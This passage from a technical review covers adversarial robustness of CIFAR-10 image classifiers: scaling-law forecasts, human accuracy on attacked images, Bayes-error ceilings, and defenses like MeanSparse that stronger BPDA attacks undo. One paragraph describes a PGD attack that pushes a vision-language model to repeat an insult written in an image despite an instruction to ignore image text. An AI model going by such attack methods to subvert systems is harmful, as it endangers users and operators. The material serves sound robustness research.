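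The formula also can't be used to locate a plateau, because it has no term for a limit and so rises forever, eventually passing 100%. The data couldn't have been used to find one either. The 320 runs span two orders of magnitude in computation, and the fitted curve rises by less than three points over that range. Curves that level off at 65% and at 90% could both fit such a short, nearly flat stretch.

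Results published before the forecast had already exceeded it. Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained the same WideResNet-70-16 for five times as long, on images from a better generator, and scored 70.69%. The power law predicts a gain of one point from five times the computation. Part of the difference comes from the missing detail that kept Debenedetti and colleagues from reproducing earlier scores. The rest arises because their law describes one training recipe with one set of a million generated images. A useful forecast needs separate terms for the number of images and their quality.

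### 232 combinations of network and data

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a forecast with those terms in 2024. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated images of seven qualities:

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
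| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

EDM is the diffusion model behind the 2023 record. PFGM++ is a related type of generator, and discriminator guidance uses a second network to correct a diffusion model's samples. The study used training sets of three or five sizes from each generator, the smallest with 5 million images, for a total of 232 combinations of network and training set. Including some later runs, it used more than 10²² FLOPs.

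Earlier studies trained networks for many epochs on a fixed set of images, but in this one a network saw almost every image only once, as is usual in scaling studies of language models. The number of images D therefore also measures the length of training, and the fitted law doesn't describe training that repeats the same images many times.

The team followed Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe, with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss. To save computation, they measured robustness with 40-step PGD, which tends to give an accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

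### The formula

They fitted the data in three ways. The one behind their main forecast adapts a formula from *Chinchilla*, a well-known scaling study of language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second as D grows. E′ is the irreducible loss, which remains when N and D are unlimited.

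Image quality enters through the last two terms:

$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. At an FID of 0, where generated images would match real ones in distribution, B′ and E′ equal B and E. At the best generator's FID of 1.65, B′ is 7.53 and E′ is 0.561.

Worse images thus raise the floor and reduce the benefit of adding more. Because these effects oppose each other, below roughly 2 million images the formula implausibly predicts better results with an FID of 1.65 than with a perfect generator. This problem does not arise within the tested range, which starts at 5 million.

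Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to runs with discriminator guidance. They then held these fixed and fitted the two quality exponents to EDM images made with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The fitted scaling law also predicted the losses for 6-step EDM and PFGM++ images, which they had left out of the fit. It failed for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

They designed another formula to cover those as well:

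$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon \ln(1+\text{FID})$$

Its constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. In the bracket, B/D shrinks as images are added, but the quality term stays the same. Once B/D is smaller than the quality term, adding images of the same quality hardly helps. With these constants, the two terms are equal at about 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54 and at about 1.3 billion for an FID of 1.65. Below, "the bottleneck formula" means this one, and "the main formula" means the simpler one.

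In the remaining method, the team found the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of computation, and fitted a power law with no floor to these values.

### Why a training step costs nine times as much

Turning these formulas into advice about computation requires knowing how much computation a training step takes. An ordinary step sends a batch through the network once (a forward pass), then computes how each weight should change (a backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the numbers passed between layers, so the whole step takes about as much as three forward passes.

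Bartoldson and colleagues counted an adversarial step in the same unit:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps: a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone | 20 |
| Output on the clean images, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Outputs on clean and attacked images for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

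An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as a forward pass. Adversarial training takes as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times the three for standard training, and the attack accounts for most of the difference. Reusing the clean output would save one forward pass.

The cost of a whole training run is then

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

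The constant is much larger here than the 6 usually used for language models, partly because of the attack and partly because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image. Debenedetti and colleagues count 77.6 billion FLOPs for one forward pass of a WideResNet-70-16 with 266 million weights. That is about 290 per weight, and 27 times 290 is about 7,800. The approximation was never off by more than 1% in Bartoldson and colleagues' runs.

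### Splitting a fixed budget

A fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Call it K, so that K = FLOPs/7822 and D = K/N. Putting this into the main formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

where α is 0.24 and β is 0.23. At the best split, then, 1% more weights and 1% more images would lower the loss equally. Solving for N and D gives

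$$N^* = G\,K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\,K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponents are 0.49 and 0.51, so the network and training set should grow at nearly the same rate. With four times the computation, both should roughly double. The envelope fits suggest that this holds only for good images. The exponents for network and data are 0.56 and 0.43 with PFGM++ images, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst EDM images. When more images add little, the extra computation is better used to enlarge the network.

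Wang, Pang and colleagues' record-setting 2023 network had 267 million weights and processed 100 million images, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For that budget and an FID of 1.65, the optimum under the main formula is about 93 million weights and 290 million images, so the network was almost three times too large and had far too little data. It was too large under all three fitting methods.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that halving the network from its compute-optimal size requires only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. Training a smaller network for longer therefore makes sense if the classifier will be used often, because a smaller network takes less computation to run.

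### The 73.71% model

The team tested this advice by training several networks whose sizes fell between the recommendations of at least two of their fits. Most of these runs used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated images.

A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation as the 2023 model, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the 2023 model, and 93.11% on clean images. Another network matched the 2023 score with 20% less training computation. A network trained only on 300 million generated images reached 71.7%, so generated images could fully replace the original photographs.

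The largest run produced the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. The network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million generated images, counting repeats, from a set of 300 million. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, seven times as many as the 2023 model and more than twice as many as AdvXL's largest ImageNet network.

The main formula can be checked against this model. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

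$$L = \frac{6.69}{(366 \times 10^6)^{0.24}} + \frac{7.53}{(500 \times 10^6)^{0.23}} + 0.561 \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

To convert loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs with discriminator guidance:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.695 gives about 73.6%. The same calculation for the two other networks, assuming that the small one used its whole budget, gives:

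| Network | Weights | Images processed | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy, 40-step PGD | Measured accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 100 million | 0.737 | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 0.728 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 0.695 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks, because AutoAttack scores are usually about a point below those of 40-step PGD. After correcting for this gap, the formula's predictions are too low by a little over a point each time, possibly because the training mix included photographs and the fitted runs had none. The formula still predicts the differences between the networks to within half a point, even though the largest run took almost six times the computation of any combination in the main fit.

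### The ceilings

With unlimited weights and images, only the irreducible loss remains. For perfect images, the main formula puts this loss at 0.48, which the straight line converts to 89.8% accuracy. This is the source of the often-repeated 90% ceiling. For images from the best generator in the study, the irreducible loss is 0.561, which converts to 83.7%.

The bottleneck formula is more pessimistic. Its quality term never goes away unless the FID is zero, so with unlimited data its floor at an FID of 1.65 is about 0.63:

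| Generated images | Main formula | Bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|
| FID 1.65 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| FID 0 | 89.8% | 86.8% |

Under AutoAttack, all four figures would be about a point lower. So with 2024 generators, unlimited scale might add 4 to 9 points to the 73.71% record.

Progress toward the ceiling is slow under the main formula, with ten times the computation removing about 24% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Starting from the record model, three successive tenfold increases add about 2.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points. Perfect images would add about 4.3 points at the record model's size, without any extra training computation.

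Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record model, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. They put human accuracy near 90%, based on a small test.

The estimate is rough because, near the formula's ceiling, changing the target accuracy by one point enormously changes the computation required. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the published constants give 88.7%. The ceiling is 89.8%, slightly below the 90.46% that the team estimated for people, so if the law holds, scaling up this recipe will not reach 90%.

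### Where the three fits disagree

The forecasts diverge well before 10³⁰. Bartoldson and colleagues list the loss that each method predicts at 10²⁵ FLOPs with PFGM++ images. Converted to accuracy, the predictions are:

| Method | Predicted loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope, no floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% |
| Bottleneck formula | 0.63 | 79% |

The three results that Bartoldson and colleagues describe as similar span eight or nine points of robust accuracy, about three times the gain their record made over the previous one. They are similar enough for choosing the size of the next network. According to the envelope fit, scaling alone, with the existing generator, would nearly reach the supposed limit for perfect images.

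The envelope fit cannot represent a floor, so its optimistic forecast isn't evidence against one. But the runs didn't directly show the floor that the other two formulas include. The largest combination in the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The main formula puts its loss at about 0.73, far above any of the floors, and the loss was still falling there. The value of E is inferred from how the curve bends over the tested range, and the forecast at 10²⁵ FLOPs assumes 40,000 times as much compute as the largest combination used. The main formula's best design at that scale has about 19 billion weights and uses 69 billion images, and nobody has trained a CIFAR-10 classifier close to that size.

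A training run of 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOPs would help to decide between the curves, but it would take 70 to 700 times as much compute as the record model.

### Weak points of the fit

Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with fewer than 100 million weights from their fits if the networks had trained on more than 10 million good images. This rule excludes 12 of the 40 runs used to fit the main constants and 52 of the 232 used to fit the bottleneck formula. The small networks had higher losses than the formula predicted because they lacked the capacity to use so much data.

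Excluding runs because they don't fit is suspect, but the effect here seems small. Including them raises the main formula's E from 0.48 to 0.49 and lowers the ceiling for perfect images from 89.8% to 89.0%. WideResNet-82-8 also did slightly better than the formula predicts, even though it has fewer than 100 million weights and trained on hundreds of millions of images, which puts it in the excluded group.

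The six-point difference between the ceilings for images with an FID of 1.65 and an FID of 0 also depends on extrapolation. The team had no images with an FID below 1.65, and the curve they assumed is steepest between 1.65 and 0. They estimated its exponent from three settings of one generator. FID is also an imperfect predictor of robustness, as the earlier tests with StyleGAN images showed.

The straight line relating loss to accuracy fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but only over the losses that the runs reached. The 90% ceiling requires extending the line from about 71% accuracy to almost 90%. If the line bends at low losses, the ceiling could be higher or lower. The lower limit on the loss also doesn't measure the share of images that no network can classify, because the TRADES loss combines clean accuracy with stability under attack and depends on the network's confidence. The recipe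 used label smoothing, which discourages full confidence, so even a network that labeled every attacked image correctly would still have some loss.

Every network in the study was a WideResNet with the same activation function. The constants A and α describe how this design benefits from more weights, and they could differ for another design. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend repeating the study with Vision Transformers on ImageNet, where AdvXL's scores showed no sign of leveling off. They also expect better algorithms and architectures to matter more than scale.

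### Evidence from later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the fit with new training runs. RobustBench doesn't provide a test either, because the CIFAR-10 models Bunzel counted there all date from 2018 to 2024.

Wu and colleagues' large Vision Transformer from 2025 is the closest thing to a test of these forecasts. It has 302 million weights and trained for 10,000 epochs, or about 500 million images if an epoch is 50,000, as in the earlier work. For a WideResNet of the same size and with the same amount of training, the main formula predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD. The transformer scored 74.97% under AutoAttack, the stronger test, even though it trained repeatedly on the same 50 million images, which the formula doesn't cover. This suggests that the formula's constants are specific to WideResNets and that a better design can raise accuracy by two or three points. The result is consistent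 with the projected ceilings, all of which are above 75%.

Another possible shift came from changing the network's final layer, which usually computes weighted sums of the features. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced it with a layer that measures how far an image's features lie from a typical example of each class. Adding this layer to the 73.71% model, with brief fine-tuning, raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in Wang's own evaluation and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. By the main formula, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten times the computation.

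Other testers need to confirm the result. The paper acknowledges that the new layer makes sudden jumps that obstruct gradient-based attacks, and its evaluation works around them with attacks on two substitute models plus Square Attack. The typical examples also depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the same image can get different answers in different batches.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) studied how the amount of training data affects a different kind of defense, networks whose output can't change by more than the input does in the L2 norm. This constraint gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, training longer on the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255. More computation without more data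 helped much less, with diminishing returns.

Those 5 points are far more than the main formula predicts at the record model's scale, where doubling the images adds about 0.8. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the number of images, flat near chance level, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Small subsets of CIFAR-10 lie on the steep part and the record model may lie where the curve has begun to flatten, so both results can be right. An S-curve fitted only to its middle section gives a poor estimate of the height of its top, and the forecasts for adversarial training have the same problem.

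They also suggest why robust learning needs so much data. They removed the 512 strongest patterns of variation from the CIFAR-10 images, leaving about 2% of the variance in pixel values. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network can't rely on such weak signals, because a small perturbation can overwrite them, so it has to learn from stronger patterns that generalize less easily.

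*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times the training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3 points, and ten times the model size lowered it by about 13. These results don't bear on the forecast, because most of the models had ordinary training and the attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks and altered styles, with no perturbation budget.

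Some of the researchers behind the 2024 forecast have since turned to other methods. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, cites the scaling laws as evidence that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise concludes from the two CIFAR-10 studies that scale alone is not a full solution for image classifiers.

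McDonald and colleagues tested whether more computation at inference could help instead, in models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, they told the model to ignore any text in the image, then used PGD to push it toward repeating an insult written there. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, so the attack had become much harder. For a model with light adversarial training, the loss barely changed (7.0 against 7.2), and for one with none, the attack succeeded. Extra computation at inference therefore seems to build on adversarial training and can't replace it.

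## 2024: how people do on the same attacked images

If training can't get a network much past 90%, one possible reason is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid, and they looked for them among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, classified all of these images. On average, the three people labeled 64% of them correctly.

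The three people worked on a web page in batches of 100 images, at home or in the office over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They classified the clean versions the same way, so each person gave 5,258 answers. They already knew CIFAR-10, and they knew from the page that the images were perturbed. GPT-4 classified only the attacked versions, with a prompt that didn't mention attacks. Mentioning them in the prompt raised its accuracy by about 5% in a small trial.

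### How 64% becomes 90.46%

The 2,629 images are the record model's failures, so they are a hard sample. To get a figure for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right under attack. The average person got about 1,675 of the others right, which gives

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 got 1,160 right, or 44.12%, and the same calculation gives it 85.31%.

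The people never classified the 7,371 images and would probably have misclassified a few. If they had misclassified 2%, the figure would fall to 89.0%.

### The 727 invalid images

People were often right even when they weren't confident, so a correct answer could be a lucky guess. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, less than the 9.5% that the average person got wrong.

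The study divides the invalid images into two kinds. "Deceptive" images, 39% of the total or about 284, led the network and most of the people to the same wrong class. In the published examples, a cat looks like a bird and a horse looks like a dog after the attack, though neither did before. "Ambiguous" images show no clear object at all. The attack alters edges, textures and colors, and one participant described part of an object as blurring into the background.

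Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. The model then has 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273, or 79.49%. They recalculated the human figure for the same images:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, assumed right on the 7,371 | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

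Removing the invalid images raises the model's score by almost six points but leaves it just as far behind people. Most of its failures are on images that people can still recognize.

The revised score is also biased in this model's favor. Every removed image was one of the model's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on another network would change the images differently and might make different ones invalid, so one fixed list of invalid images wouldn't work for every model.

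### How much of the error the attack caused

People also misclassified some of the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked images, which could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter of the clean accuracy. The two readings give similar estimates:

| | 25 points lower | A quarter lower |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the clean versions | 88.7% | 84.9% |
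| Average errors on the clean versions | 297 | 396 |
| Average errors on the attacked versions | 954 | 954 |
| Errors added by the attack | 657 | 558 |
| Added errors as a share of the test set | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The attack therefore accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of the human error. The rest occurs even without the attack, because many of these pictures are hard to recognize or have doubtful labels. The network misclassified 632 of them without any attack. AutoAttack normally skips images that a model already gets wrong, so people probably saw those 632 unaltered both times. If so, the whole drop in human accuracy came from the other 1,997 images, where it was about 30 points.

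Under the same assumption about the 7,371 easier images, people would score 96 to 97% on the clean test set. That is a fairer baseline than 100% for judging how much the attack harms human recognition.

The rule for invalid images doesn't make this correction. It uses only the answers to the attacked versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unrecognizable before the attack.

### What the number measures

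AutoAttack made these images to fool a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the results don't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them. An attack that searched for the changes that confuse people most could bring human accuracy well below 90% within the same perturbation budget.

A network could in principle score above 90.46% by recovering labels that people can't see. An attacked image of a horse may look like a dog to people but still contain enough traces of the horse for a classifier to find. Dai and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible error on the known CIFAR-10 images is zero for this budget.

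Human accuracy also depends on which network is attacked. Attacks on ordinarily trained networks mostly look like faint noise to people, whereas attacks on robust networks tend to change visible features. If Bartoldson and colleagues had used images made to fool an ordinary network, people would probably have done nearly as well as on clean images. Their 90.46% applies to this model's failures rather than to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in general.

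### Is the match with the forecast a coincidence?

The main scaling formula levels off at 89.8% for perfect generated images, less than a point from the human figure. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the closeness as support for both results. They also found a plausible reason for it, which is that the attacks used in training can spoil images too. A ten-step training attack turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training then penalizes the network for not labeling this picture a horse, which could leave a loss that more data and larger networks can't remove.

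The numerical agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers depend on the method used. The team's second formula gives a ceiling of 86.8%, and both formulas predict lower ceilings for the generators available in 2024. Using AutoAttack would also lower the forecast by about a point. For humans, counting only invalid images gives 92.7%, and counting only the errors that the attack added gives 93 to 94%.

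The two figures also concern different networks. The forecast is for a network with unlimited size and training data, while people judged images that fooled the record model, which scores 73.71%. A better test would repeat the human study on a series of increasingly robust networks. If invalid images cause the ceiling, they should make up a growing share of the failures as robustness improves. They make up 28% of the record model's failures.

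So the agreement within a point is probably partly luck. The human test still gives good reason to expect that the score of a network that sees as people do would level off below 100%, though not necessarily at 90%.

### Earlier experiments on people and monkeys

Other experiments also found that attacks designed on networks can mislead people, although most used larger changes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ordinarily trained ImageNet networks at once. To make the networks more like human vision, they added a first layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They then showed 38 people the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering masks, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as dog and cat.

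People were less accurate on the attacked images. Noise alone could have caused this, so the team also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down before adding them to the image. People made more errors with the unflipped perturbations, but the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and marginal for spiders and snakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an airplane, and they chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

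The attacks changed color values by up to 32 levels, four times the CIFAR budget, and by up to 40 levels in the test with no correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. This judgment rests mostly on printed images that readers can check themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the timed experiment.

Robust networks produce more misleading images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training to change ImageNet pictures within an L2 budget. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and gave them nine classes to choose from. At an L2 budget of 30, with a network trained at a budget of 3:

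- About 90% of answers no longer named the original class.
- When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had little effect, and so did blending in a picture of the target class. Results varied little for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so very brief viewing doesn't explain them, though it might explain the 2018 result. People were still less sensitive than the networks, typically needing a change about twice as large for the same level of disruption.

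An attack with an L2 budget of 30 can change every color value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about 20 levels, five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. For comparison, the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures is 130. Gaziv and colleagues found that targeted changes began to have a measurable effect at an L2 budget of about 9, while changing every value by 4 levels gives an L2 length of about 6. Invalid images may therefore be rarer on the ImageNet benchmark than on CIFAR-10, but nobody seems to have counted them.

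Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested smaller changes on the brain itself. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognize objects. They couldn't compute gradients through a brain, so they fitted a network to the recordings and attacked that network. They then showed the resulting images to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days, and the attacks became more effective.

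The recorded sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Changing a picture from a site's least preferred class by an L2 distance of about 2.5 was enough to make the site respond as strongly as it did to a picture from its most preferred class. The true sensitivity could be higher, because the fitted network only approximates the brain.

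That result concerns individual sites, but recognition depends on many neurons together. Guo and colleagues suggest that later processing may correct the errors, or that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than people assume, but their experiment didn't test which explanation is right.

The table shows the changes on a common scale. Its values for the L2 budgets are based on the assumption that the attack spreads the change evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

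| Images | Budget | Change per color value, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey recordings, Guo and colleagues | L2, 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 6.6 |
| ImageNet benchmark | L-infinity, 4/255 | up to 4 |
| CIFAR-10 test, Bartoldson and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | up to 8 |
| Main result of Gaziv and colleagues | L2, 30 | about 20 |
| Brief viewing, Elsayed and colleagues | L-infinity, 32/255 or 40/255 | up to 32 or 40 |

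Bartoldson and colleagues' result stands out because people failed on attacks within the benchmark's own budget, even with no time limit. The low resolution probably contributes, since a 32-by-32-pixel image has little detail even before the attack.

### Human studies since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images online as a quiz to collect more answers, but no larger study of people on the same CIFAR-10 attacks appears to have followed. The closest later observation is an informal one in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, which describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images, both within the 8/255 budget. The attack had made a classifier that combines several resolutions mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Most of the audience made the same mistakes when choosing from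 a short list of classes. Two selected images aren't enough to estimate how common such cases are.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people, but only about whether an image had been perturbed. People can notice a perturbation and still recognize the object, so their answers don't show which images are invalid.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a larger study from November 2026, tests whether robust networks and people put images in the same classes. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments per picture.

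On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because a person's choice always agrees with exactly one of the two networks. No network did clearly better than the others, although one with human-like judgment would have.

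The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pictures, so agreement would be higher on ordinary photographs.

This limits what one can conclude from the deceptive images. Robust networks and people sometimes make the same mistake, but most of the record model's failures on CIFAR-10 were on images that people classified correctly. Only about 11% of its failures were deceptive by Bartoldson and colleagues' definition.

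### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Another approach looks for a limit in the data itself, without testing people or networks. It starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on clean images. Suppose that 70% of the animals that would produce a certain blurry picture are cats and 30% are dogs. The best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. If p(k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k, the Bayes error is the average

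$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\,\big]$$

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this to robustness. A robust classifier has to give an image's label to every picture within the budget around it. They represent this by spreading each image's probability evenly over that region. This can make the classes overlap more, so the Bayes error stays the same or rises. To get a limit on robust accuracy, they also count every image too close to the boundary between the spread-out classes as an error.

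For CIFAR-10 this gives a ceiling of 67.49%, yet the record model scores 73.71%. Zhang and Sun's ceiling is for a budget of 2/255. The record is for 8/255, where robustness is harder, so at 2/255 the record model would exceed the ceiling by at least as much.

Part of the explanation could be how people measure robustness. Zhang and Sun compare their ceiling with certified accuracy, a proven lower bound. Their own figure for certified training on CIFAR-10 is 60.12%, which is below the ceiling. AutoAttack scores are upper estimates, but the attack would have to miss adversarial examples on more than 6% of the test images for the record to be consistent with this ceiling.

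An error in the ceiling is more likely. Nobody knows the true probabilities for images, so Zhang and Sun estimated them with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds the bumps up. This works well in two dimensions, but 50,000 examples are far too few for a reliable estimate in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image. The smoothing can also make separate classes appear to overlap.

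Their formula can also overstate the unavoidable error. Suppose an image is a single number, cats have values up to 100, horses have values from 105, and the budget is 2. An attacker can raise a cat to at most 102 and lower a horse to at least 103, so a classifier that divides them at 102.5 never fails. The formula spreads the classes once, to 102 and 103, and then again to locate the boundary region, which runs from 101 to 104. It counts the once-spread cats above 101 and horses below 104 as errors, although the 102.5 cutoff classifies them all correctly.

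Zhang and Sun also define a stricter kind of robustness, under which each nearby picture's own label must be certain and correct. Benchmarks reuse the original image's label for those pictures because their true labels are unknown. A benchmark score can therefore exceed the stricter limit without contradicting it. On CIFAR-10, the stricter definition lowered the certified accuracy of their network from 60.12% to 54.26%.

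Zhang and Sun respond to the objection that real image classes are well separated by arguing that photographs lose information. They cite a relabeling project in which annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. Some of those images are truly ambiguous, but a single careless answer also counts as a disagreement, so this figure can't be used to estimate the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun's own estimates for clean images are much lower, between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures.

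*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the same idea to a weaker requirement, which allows a small share of the permitted changes to fool the classifier. The resulting limit corresponds to full robustness within a much smaller budget. This looser limit doesn't apply to the scores from adversarial training, which aims at the worst permitted change.

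## 2021 to 2026: records that stronger attacks lowered

Since 2021, some CIFAR models have set accuracy records under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks later erased their gains. In the clearest cases, the model was an adversarially trained network with an added component that obstructs gradients.

AutoAttack can miss this weakness because Square Attack, its only attack that doesn't use gradients, is usually much weaker on a robust network than the other three. A component that hides only part of the gradient can therefore raise the score without triggering AutoAttack's automatic warning. Croce and colleagues worried that designers would adapt their defenses to a fixed test, and invited other researchers to re-test entries with adaptive attacks.

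### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, published in June 2024, changes a finished network without retraining it. It adds an operator at the activation functions that acts on features, the numbers passing between layers. If a feature a has the average value μ, the operator replaces any value within a threshold T of that average with the average itself:

$$g(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

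The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for accuracy but help an attacker. Suppose μ is 2.0 and T is 0.3. If an attack moves a feature from 2.1 to 2.25, the output stays at 2.0. But if it moves the feature from 2.25 to 2.35, the output jumps from 2.0 to 2.35, more than three times the attacker's change. The operator therefore cancels some changes and enlarges others, and only a test can show which effect is larger.

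The flat region also interferes with the test. The output there doesn't depend on the input, so the gradient is zero and PGD gets no information through that feature, even when a slightly larger change would move it out of the region.

Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the real network forward, including the operator, but computes the gradient with the operator replaced by a similar function that has a useful slope, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The gradient is only approximate, but the attacker checks every resulting image on the real network, so any adversarial example found is genuine.

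RobustBench records the result of running both of AutoAttack's APGD attacks with BPDA:

| Network | Unmodified | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

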